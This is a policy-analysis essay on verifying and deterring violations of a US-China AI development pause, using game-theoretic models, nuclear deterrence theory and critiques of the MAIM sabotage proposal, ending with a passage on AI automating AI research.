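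The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity (8 kg of plutonium) in one action, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts that add up. Inspectors look for abrupt diversion through extra inspections between annual stocktakings, and for protracted diversion by checking whether the plant's accounts balance. The accounts never balance exactly. At reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, Cochran puts the unexplained difference at 0.5–1% of what passes through. A pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year processes about 800 kg of plutonium, so 1% is one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran thinks a state could take a significant quantity from one in about a month without detection.

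The agency says it aims to deter through the risk of early detection, but considers the strength of that deterrence essentially impossible to quantify. A recent model of an agreement on artificial intelligence does quantify it, however, by assigning values to what each side stands to gain and lose.

### A pause between two AI powers

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks when two rival countries could agree to pause the development of more capable AI. He has in mind proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. His model has a leader and a follower, and either country could be the leader.

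The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and by absorbing ideas from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but each month it closes only about 10.6% of the remaining gap, so it helps very little once the gap is narrow. If the leader stops, the follower must cover the last stretch mostly through its own slow research, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

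During an agreed pause, both countries stop work on making AI more capable but continue their safety research. If the follower secretly keeps making its AI more capable, the leader must discover this and restart its own programme before the follower catches up. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. It is 12 months at the start of the pause.

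Gan gives each country the following payoffs, with the leader's first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs form another prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each side, and a breakout that the rival does not answer is worth 3.2. A contested race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6.

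The four numbers come from simpler assumptions. A country values survival at 1 and sole control of the technology at a further 4, and it expects to get half of that 4 if both countries pause or both race. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. A race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

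### How much monitoring deters a breakout

In the model, evidence of a secret advance turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that none turns up during a window of w months is e^(−mw). If the leader gets a finding in time, it restarts and both countries get the race payoff of 1.0. If not, the follower gets 3.2. A secret advance is therefore worth

3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)).

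The follower complies if this is no more than 2.5. Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, and taking logarithms gives

**m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0))/w = 0.383/w.**

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the chance of a finding within the window is only 32%. This is enough because the follower gains 0.7 over cooperation if the breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a breakout is worthwhile only if the odds of success are better than about two to one.

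The leader's response only restores the race that would have existed without the agreement, and Iklé considered that a weak deterrent. The threat works here because both countries value the pause much more than the race. A government that saw little danger in racing would be closer to Iklé's cheater, with little to lose if the agreement collapsed.

At 0.032 findings a month, the average wait for a finding is about 31 months. Inspectors who searched indefinitely would discover every secret advance, but about two-thirds of the discoveries would come after the window had closed. Raising the chance of discovery in later years would not strengthen deterrence in this model. Doubling m during the first 12 months would raise the chance of a timely finding from 32% to 53%.

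Monitoring good enough to discourage a rational government may give very little protection against a reckless one. If the follower tries a breakout anyway, because its leaders misjudge the odds or want control more than the model assumes, it succeeds 68% of the time. To hold that figure to 5%, the two countries would need about 0.25 findings a month, nearly eight times as many as deterrence requires.

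Gan also assumes that monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m, whatever happens afterwards. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Voluntary monitoring can satisfy the condition for deterrence in this example, but even at that limit, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time.

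### Why the window shrinks

The capability gap stays fixed while both countries comply, but the follower becomes able to close it faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during the pause. Research has diminishing returns to computing power, so the follower's research capacity doubles only once a year. After 24 months it has quadrupled, and a secret programme launched then would catch up with the leader much sooner than one launched at the start. The window shrinks to about half its original length rather than a quarter because diffusion does not speed up in the same way.

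| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Monitoring at the limit of 0.056 findings a month can deter a breakout only while the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, and the window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that the agreement is no longer worth its cost, although nobody has cheated. The leader's lead has not changed since the first day, so an observer who looked only at the gap between the two countries' AI systems would have no warning.

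The date when cooperation fails is sensitive to the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. The agreement fails at month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and at month 10.9 if it needs two. Faster growth in computing power also makes cooperation fail sooner, after month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months.

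Gan's proposed pause lasts 36 months. From month 31.8, the follower no longer has time to catch up secretly before the leader restarts. This suggests that a shorter pause could keep the agreement in force. If the pause ended at about month 25, roughly six months would remain at month 18.9, less than the 6.89 months the follower would then need to catch up. But the leader could still restart with a much smaller lead, a loss that Gan's payoffs do not include.

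The five years envisaged in Plan A would be much harder to sustain. One remedy in the model is for both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors confirm it. Gan's simulations suggest that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. The same cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends cooperation to month 25.5. A safer pause makes cheating less tempting and gives both countries reason to spend more on monitoring.

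Another remedy would be a freeze on new chips. The window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a freeze would keep the window constant. But ordinary customers use the same chips, so a freeze would also restrict other uses of computing in both economies. Gan does not estimate the economic cost of this option, because computing power in his model grows whatever the countries decide.

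### Rivals close to equal

A follower with less computing power than the leader depends heavily on diffusion, which fades just as the follower is about to catch up, but a follower with equal computing power does not have this problem. If it is still six months behind at the start of the pause, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country will pay for, so the agreement cannot begin. At the same cost, a pause would be possible only if the leader were at least 11.6 months ahead. Halving the cost of monitoring would also let the two countries agree, by lowering the required window to 3.45 months.

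If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the violator ahead, so there is no window for a response. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to be decisive. He measures the lead by the progress a country would make in a given number of months at full speed from the start of the pause.

| Lead that is decisive (months of progress) | Window at the start | Window at month 24 | Last month of cooperation |
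| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6.0 | 1.71 | never possible |
| 9 | 9.0 | 2.72 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 3.86 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 18.0 | 6.52 | 22.8 |

The third row shows how growing research capacity shortens the window. At month 24 each country can do research four times as fast as at the start, and its capacity is still growing. It can therefore do as much research in 3.86 months as it could in the first year. Each country faces this deadline and must worry about the other.

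Cooperation ends sooner if the leader has better prospects than the follower. Suppose the leader expects 55% of control from a contested race or a shared pause, and the follower 45%. The follower then gains less from cooperating but would gain just as much from a successful breakout. Deterring it takes closer monitoring, yet it will accept less monitoring, so cooperation ends at month 10.8. If the leader expects 60%, cooperation ends at month 2.9.

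The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. This is generous, because the leader's computing power grows too. If the progress the leader could make in 12 months early on would be decisive, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and cooperation fails at month 12.4.

### Whether the victim would really restart

A timely finding deters the follower only if the follower expects the leader to respond. In the main example, the leader's threat to restart is credible because restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. By restarting, the leader regains half the control of the technology, which is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 after allowing for the 40% chance of catastrophe. It also spends 0.6 more on development and loses 0.2 because the race endangers its survival, which leaves a net gain of 0.4.

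The threat to restart the race depends on the race being only moderately dangerous. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the leader would rather wait than restart if a race carried more than a 53% chance of catastrophe. A follower that knew this could advance openly. No amount of monitoring would help, because the leader would choose not to respond even if it learned of the violation in time.

This is a serious problem for agreements meant to prevent a catastrophe. Fear may well make leaders willing to impose sanctions or attack the offending project, as *The Closing Window* argued. But if they can respond only by resuming the dangerous activity, fear makes them less willing to respond.

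The range can be narrow in Gan's simulations, where racing from the start of the pause leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, twice the 40% in his payoff table. At that risk, the leader's threat to restart is not credible until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race survivable enough. By month 10.4 monitoring is too expensive. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the beginning, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days at the normal cost of monitoring, or until month 5.3 at half that cost.

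### What the example can establish

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, and also chose the costs and risks in the game. The figures for AI progress come mostly from the AI Futures Project's judgments or from his own assumptions. Doubling the time AI takes to develop moves the date only to month 19.1, but changing the payoffs or the cost of monitoring moves it by many months or rules out cooperation altogether. The more general result is that the window eventually closes if research capacity keeps growing while the gap stays the same.

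The model also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive. Gan points out that his simulation of AI progress does not support this assumption. In the simulation, a follower that advances from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader then restarts, moves much faster, and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something with lasting effect, such as an attack or a settlement on its own terms. If it cannot, the leader has far longer to respond than the model allows.

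Each game covers one round of decisions. A country that starts a secret programme cannot abandon it, and nobody can punish a breakout once it has succeeded. Ruling out later punishment is reasonable if the violator has permanently removed its rival, but not if the leader or other countries can still impose sanctions. Repeated agreements could also restrain the follower by giving it more to lose. Gan also leaves out false findings, which would make cooperation harder.

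### When the evidence comes late

Attribution after the window closes has no effect in Gan's game, because the follower has already received its 3.2. It would have an effect if a later penalty could still hurt the follower. Suppose the leader could always prove the breakout eventually and then impose a penalty that the follower, when deciding whether to break out, valued as a loss of 0.7. The breakout would be worth 3.2 − 0.7 = 2.5, the same as cooperation, and the threat would deter it without timely findings. If the leader could prove only half of successful breakouts, the penalty would have to be 1.4.

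Smaller penalties can still reduce the burden on monitoring. If the follower later loses 0.35 after every successful breakout, the required rate at the start of the pause falls from 0.032 to about 0.017 findings a month. The shortest window that can support the agreement falls from 6.89 months to about 3.8, which would keep the agreement going until month 31.8. Slow investigators and prosecutors are therefore still useful, as long as the violator remains exposed to trade sanctions or another loss it cares about. If the breakout gives it control over everyone who might impose those losses, the prospect of later proof will not deter it.

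The leader may not need full attribution to respond before the window closes. It can restart its own programme without knowing whether a company acted alone or had its government's support, because the follower's country is catching up in either case. A court would need to know this before punishing anyone.

Restarting on weak evidence is also risky, since each country loses 1.5 if a false alarm turns a pause into a race. The advisers who designed the IAEA's detection goals had to set a probability of false alarm, as well as the amount of material, the time to detection and the chance of detection. If inspectors had a 1% chance each month of reporting a breakout that was not happening, and the leader always believed them, about 30% of 36-month pauses would end by mistake. Checking each report for two months, about as long as Anthropic took to publicly name a culprit after noticing the 2025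 espionage campaign, would prevent some of these errors. But in Gan's example, a two-month delay ends cooperation at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

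## Whether threatened retaliation can deter a decisive act

Nuclear deterrence looks like a counterexample to much of this. A large nuclear attack is about the most destructive violation anyone could commit, and the main deterrent is the threat of punishment afterwards. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, note wide agreement that nuclear weapons did much to keep the superpowers from fighting each other directly in the Cold War, and equally wide agreement that the spread of semi-automatic weapons is fuelling civil wars in Africa. If both views are right, threats have prevented the largest violations while failing to prevent many smaller ones.

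The Cold War is only one case, and several decades without nuclear war would be fairly likely even if the yearly risk had been 1%. But there are also theoretical reasons to expect nuclear threats to work under fairly specific conditions.

### The premises of nuclear deterrence

The argument has four premises: some of the victim's weapons survive the first strike, the victim knows who attacked, the damage it can do in return exceeds anything the attacker could gain, and the attacker believes the victim will retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), give a longer list in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They add, among other things, that a nuclear launch is an unmistakable red line and that the weapons are very unlikely to launch themselves.

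The result of the earlier model, in which A could remove B for good, depends heavily on the first premise. At δ = 0.9, attacking was worth 45 to A and complying was worth 30. Suppose that with probability r some of B's missiles survive and devastate A, whose payoff is then −60 in every later period instead of 6. The attack is then worth 45 − 594r, so A does no better by attacking than by complying if r is at least about 2.5%. At δ = 0.99 the required r is 4.4%, and it never exceeds 4.6%, however patient A is. Patience favoured attack in the earlier model because the gains from dominance lasted for ever. The damage from retaliation also lasts for ever, so a more patient A gives more weight to that as well.

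If B has ten hidden submarines and A has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance that at least one survives is 65%. If A's chance against each is 99%, the chance that at least one survives is still almost 10%, which is enough to deter A. These figures assume that the searches succeed or fail independently. A sensor that could find one submarine might well find all ten, and then r could be as low as 1%, which is too low to deter A.

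Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive weapons and star wars*, write that early in the Cold War the slightest chance of one Soviet weapon hitting American territory was enough to keep the White House from striking first. In the model, a small probability of retaliation deters because the penalty is far larger than the gain. The second premise is also fairly secure for missiles, since the victim can see where they come from, but it would be much less secure for a bomb hidden in a shipping container.

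The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Once A has destroyed most of B, retaliating saves nobody, and B's surviving commanders may prefer not to. The usual repeated-game answer is that an attack leads to permanent conflict. Giacomello and Lambertini doubt this would happen between two countries with large nuclear arsenals, because the first exchange might leave nobody able to continue. They replace permanent conflict with a single round of very heavy mutual attack, after which both sides return to peace. If either side refuses to take part, the round repeats until both do.

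In their model, peace then requires a δ of at least z/4, where z is the benefit a country gets from its own strike relative to the harm it suffers from an equal one. A δ of one quarter is therefore enough for any country that would lose more from being struck than it would gain from striking. This means that retaliation can deter without lasting long, if it is heavy enough. But this threat is implausible too, because it is hard to imagine governments making peace on schedule after a nuclear exchange.

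Schelling had a different answer, which the columnist Andreas Kluth recalls in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. Two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike one, because both would burn, but either can behave in a way that makes an accidental fire more likely. On this view, an attacker can be deterred even if it doubts that B would calmly decide to retaliate, as long as it thinks somebody might do so out of anger, confusion or standing orders. In the model, a one-in-twenty chance of retaliation would be enough.

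The threat of retaliation can deter a catastrophic attack as long as the means of retaliating would survive it. A strike that kills millions leaves the threat intact if it misses the submarines that would retaliate, while disabling all of those submarines would remove the threat even if nobody died. But if the threat fails to prevent the attack, retaliating only adds to the deaths.

### Smaller conflicts under a nuclear threat

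The stability–instability paradox is the idea that a stable nuclear balance can encourage lesser conflicts. If two states are confident that neither will risk a nuclear war, each can be bolder in small disputes.

Suppose A wants a border district worth 10. A raid has a 20% chance of capturing it and an invasion 60%. Without nuclear weapons, the invasion has an expected value of 6 and the raid 2, so A invades. Now suppose a nuclear war is worth −1,000 to A, and the raid has a 0.1% chance of causing one and the invasion 2%. The expected value of the raid is now 2 − 1 = 1 and that of the invasion is 6 − 20 = −14, so A launches the raid instead of invading.

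A model of nuclear brinkmanship summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative has a similar result. In the model, a challenger that uses more military power also runs more risk. As this trade-off gets sharper, very violent conflict becomes less likely and conflict at lower levels becomes more likely. The challenger holds back because it fears escalation, whereas in the usual explanation it acts because it feels safe from escalation. Either mechanism could explain Altman's finding that after 1945 states increasingly seized small, ungarrisoned places.

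Similarly, people claim that a threat of massive retaliation may deter a cyberattack that would black out a country, but do little about intrusions that fall short of an armed attack, meaning one serious enough to justify force in self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would trigger retaliation.

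The intact power grid is weak evidence of deterrence, because a rival would have little reason to black out the United States except in a war. There is much better evidence that smaller intrusions continue. FireEye recorded many, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* refers to repeated state-sponsored Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. Nobody would expect a nuclear threat to stop such intrusions. Indictments and sanctions are more believable penalties for a stolen design.

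### Why a shield can encourage an attack

If retaliation deters, anything that protects an attacker from retaliation weakens deterrence, even a purely defensive weapon. The United States began deploying a new missile defence system in 2002, after withdrawing from a 1972 treaty with Moscow that restricted such systems. Washington argued that the system would only limit the damage from an incoming strike, but Russia and China called it destabilising.

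Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, model the dispute as a repeated game in which an attack leads to permanent conflict. A shield makes that conflict less harmful to its owner, whoever started it. In the game between A and B, suppose a shield raises A's payoff in open conflict from 1 to 2. The lowest δ at which A will keep the peace then rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With a payoff of 2.5, the threshold is 0.8, and with a payoff of 3, A will attack however patient it is.

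This calculation leaves out the fear of being attacked. Chassang and Padró i Miquel distinguish the predatory incentive, the gain from attacking a peaceful rival, from the preemptive incentive, the gain from attacking a rival that is about to attack. If both countries know everything about each other's payoffs, only the predatory incentive matters. If each has slightly different information about the benefits of peace, it must also worry that the other will strike, and peace lasts only if staying peaceful is safe enough despite that doubt. With the payoffs of A and B, this raises the threshold for δ to 0.6, the same figure the stricter test gave for the laboratory experiments.

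A shield can then make peace easier to sustain. Suppose δ is 0.55 and A acquires a shield. The shield raises A's payoff from 0 to 1 if B attacks by surprise, but only from 1 to 1.1 in open conflict, and it reduces B's gain from striking first by 0.1. Peace becomes sustainable because waiting is now much less dangerous for A.

This benefit matters less the more patient the countries are, because a shield reduces the fear of surprise only in the first period of a war but weakens retaliation in every later one. For the shield in this example to help keep the peace, its benefit to a surprised A must be at least 0.13 at δ = 0.55, 0.99 at δ = 0.9 and 10.9 at δ = 0.99. The last figure is impossible here, since A would then do better by being caught off guard than by fighting from the start. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that one country's shield will usually be destabilising if both countries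 are patient.

Giacomello and Lambertini reach a compatible conclusion using a single round of punishment. If both countries have equally good shields, the gain from attacking and the harm from retaliation shrink in the same proportion, so the required δ does not change. If only one country has a shield, it is more tempted to strike. Other scholars disagree, and the two papers even cite the same 2003 article by Powell for opposite conclusions about missile defence.

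An alliance can protect a victim without protecting an aggressor. If a third country promises to help A only when another country attacks A first, A has less reason to attack out of fear, and the promise doesn't make attacking for gain more attractive. This works only if the ally can tell who started the war. Otherwise the ally may end up helping an aggressor, which is also the drawback of a shield.

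Fear of surprise attack may also explain why nuclear weapons and rifles affect peace differently. Suppose peace is worth 30 to each side and a surprise attack 25, and that being surprised leaves a side 3 worse off than fighting from the start. Peace holds, because attacking forgoes 5 and waiting risks only 3. New rifles might reduce the value of attacking to 23 but raise the extra loss from being surprised to 9. Attacking then forgoes 7 and waiting risks 9, so peace fails. With nuclear weapons, attacking might be worth −500 and the extra loss might be 50, so peace holds again. Chassang and Padró i Miquel derive this pattern from theory, which doesn't establish that fear of surprise drives Africa's civil wars.

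### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a version of nuclear deterrence for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state fears that an AI project will let a rival dominate everyone else, it threatens to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rival can make the same threat, so each has reason not to seek dominance through AI.

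The possible attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unconnected with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe such attacks as preemption and compare them to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

If superintelligence would bring such dominance, which is a separate question, MAIM at least addresses the main weakness of later punishment, because the victim acts while it still can.

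*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the MAIM proposal mixes two kinds of deterrence. Sabotaging the project is denial, while attacking a port or a power station is punishment, because it hurts the rival whether or not the project succeeds. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it works. If saboteurs can only stop the project, they need a 90% chance of stopping it to make it not worth starting. If they will also inflict damage worth 50 on a rival for starting it, they need only a 40% chance.

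Denial through sabotage may be too weak on its own. MIRI points out that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier version, and that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have sabotaged. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but only slowed them. These exercises are a small sample of people's guesses, but their outcome is plausible as long as both countries can repair what they lose. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on broader punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war.

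Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up in response to a threat or ignores the threat and suffers the attack, so it may as well carry on. In the example, a developer that has already spent its 10 loses nothing more if the saboteurs succeed and wins 100 if they fail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether. They aim to delay destabilising projects for some years while states build something more stable, and a rival that must protect its data centres has less to spend on research. This reasonably defends sabotage as a way to gain time, but it gives less support to the claim that the threat alone will stop anybody. The value of a delay also depends on how far behind a country is. Six months may let a country that is six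 months behind catch up, but may do little for one that is five years behind.

### Recognising a dangerous project

Nuclear powers can wait until a missile has been launched, but a state relying on MAIM has to attack earlier, while its rival is still building something that may or may not become dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney see no clear red line in AI development, and they doubt that rivals could observe that development clearly, especially if a project moved underground or spread across many sites. A leading state could also advance in small steps (salami tactics), with each larger training run looking much like the last.

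MIRI adds that a new model's abilities are hard to predict even for its developers, and that users can extend them after training. A foreign government has to judge them from a distance. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections, but MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need a way to detect violations before it could threaten to punish them.

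Suppose intelligence agencies recognise 80% of dangerous projects but also mistake 5% of ordinary ones for dangerous. If one project in twenty is dangerous, only 46% of their alarms will be correct, so a government that attacked on every alarm would hit ordinary projects slightly more often than dangerous ones. Each ordinary project would still be much less likely to be attacked than a dangerous one. But if the mistakes were independent, a rival with twenty ordinary projects would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one attacked. It would then have less reason to trust that complying would protect it.

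Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise lines. They do propose one, which they call an intelligence recursion, where a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI without people. But they also argue that ambiguity can help, as it does in laws that require "reasonable" behaviour. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the example of Russian jets near NATO territory. No public rule specifies exactly which actions would get a pilot shot down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if no action would.

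This reply refutes the claim that a vague threat cannot deter at all. It is less convincing about AI, because NATO can see the jets and will survive if it reacts to one too late. A vague line is safest when it lies well short of disaster. MIRI objects that Hendrycks and his colleagues draw theirs as late as possible, at the point where AI systems capable of a recursion are already working.

How late that is depends on how fast a recursion would be. MIRI notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days or weeks, and reply that most projections give months to years, which would leave enough time. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so the disagreement rests on forecasts. Even several months may be too short for an escalation ladder. If a government spends two months on each of four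 rungs to see whether its rival backs down, it would not reach the strongest threats, on the fourth rung, until the seventh month, after a six-month recursion had finished.

MIRI would move the line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are easier to monitor. This would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier lines, and argue that their recommended inspections would help enforce them. The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest, and MIRI has the better case about where to start.

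Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger argument about attribution. Wildeford and Delaney object to MAIM partly because AI attacks are hard to trace, but a saboteur only needs to find the project, and a developer may fear sabotage even if it could never prove who was responsible. Anonymity does weaken the escalation ladder, however, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early attacks to warn the rival that worse will follow, and an unexplained equipment failure gives little warning.

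### Threatening the saboteur

Wildeford and Delaney consider credibility MAIM's biggest problem, because the target of an attack can retaliate. A Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project might count as damaging enough for the nuclear response the 2018 review described, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

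Suppose they value being dominated at −200 and nuclear war at −1,000. The last column of the table shows how likely domination must be, if they do nothing, for each attack to be worthwhile.

| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of causing nuclear war | Required chance of domination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert cyberattack | 20% | 1% | 25% |
| Missile strike | 60% | 10% | 83% |

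If the United States could raise the risk of nuclear war after a missile strike to 15%, the strike would not be worthwhile even if domination were certain. Wildeford and Delaney mention this as an alternative American strategy, in which the United States could promise massive retaliation, harden its data centres and conceal its progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

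These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the stability–instability paradox could affect MAIM. The threat of a cyberattack is believable because the attack is unlikely to start a war, but for the same reason the attack may not do enough. According to TechRadar, the former American official Jacob Stokes also thinks that cyberattacks on a rival's AI might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and he regards missile strikes as the most dangerous option. States might well settle into frequent sabotage that leaves the main projects running, as the players did in MIRI's exercises.

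Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect norms to adapt as governments understand the danger. They note that few people in 1930 would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously. Norms may already be changing in one respect, since TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and knocked some American military capabilities offline. But the target of sabotage decides whether to retaliate, and it may not accept that the attack was self-defence.

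Hardened data centres raise the same problem as missile shields. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel's result supports this advice if only one side hardens. Giacomello and Lambertini's reassurance about equal shields doesn't apply here, because hardening reduces the chance of sabotage without reducing the prize for success. But a data centre open to a rival's saboteurs may also be open to criminals. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM have reason to oppose the strongest level of cybersecurity, which many others would want as protection against criminals.

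Delaney divides the forecast that MAIM will restrain the United States into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that cause a delay of at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. He describes the product, about 25%, as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. But the second step already includes that delay, so his figures imply a 42% chance of the delay and a 25% chance that the United States also backs down. These are one analyst's judgments, but a critic would probably be right to give sabotage a substantial chance of causing delay and a much smaller chance of forcing restraint.

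### Racing despite a shared danger

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that deterrence fails if the first country to build human-level AI wins permanent supremacy, because its rival cannot retaliate later. Each country then has reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does, since everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gains supremacy. The article concludes that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because they consider certain defeat worse, a situation it calls the "suicide region".

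*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this idea mathematically. A state deploys an AI system out of fear of its rival once the system's value passes one threshold, but without that fear it would deploy only above a second, higher threshold. The suicide region lies between the two. A greater loss from catastrophe raises the second threshold but not the first. Suppose deployment has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 100. A state without rivals would wait until the system was worth 30, but a state that fears its rival would deploy at 10. If the loss doubles to 200, the upper threshold rises to 60 and the lower one stays at 10, so the region widens from 20 to 50.

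The lower threshold holds only if a state expects to suffer the catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, and this assumption is the weak point of the argument. A state has good reason to discount a risk it cannot change, but it has no such reason if joining would increase the risk.

In Gan's payoffs, survival is worth 1 and an equal share of control adds 2. If the chance of catastrophe is 60% whether one country races or both do, joining a rival's race is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.8 = 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the country joins. If the chance is 20% when only the rival races and 60% when both do, joining is still worth 0.4 but waiting is worth 0.6, so the country waits. The Lowy argument therefore holds if the rival would race just as recklessly alone, but may fail if competition makes the race reckless.

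Kluth suggests that the AI race may resemble the game of Chicken more than the prisoner's dilemma. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. With Gan's payoffs and a 60% risk from a two-sided race, the game is Chicken, because each country prefers to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races. Fear of catastrophe restrains whichever country believes its rival will not stop. But this gives each country a reason to seem more reckless than its rival, and if both try, the result may be catastrophe. Roussel (2026) is more hopeful, proposing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

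The Lowy article is right that a threat to retaliate after losing everything does not deter. Its argument is less persuasive when applied to sabotage during the race, which lowers the target's chance of winning while both sides can still act. Two RAND proposals would instead reduce the fear of losing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) aims to deter AI-fuelled conflict through resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to launch an unsafe system or bomb a data centre. It would also keep the means to punish an attack, as a nuclear power does with hidden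 submarines.

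## AI uses that could bring lasting advantage or uncontainable harm

The danger of a temporary lead in AI depends on what the leader could do before it ended. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across every kind of power indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could provide one. Other uses of AI might do permanent damage without giving anybody an advantage. In either case, the relevant questions are whether the gain exceeds any penalty, whether the punisher survives, and whether anyone can stop the harm.

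### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. By Anthropic's count, the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing computers could do the work of millions of such researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

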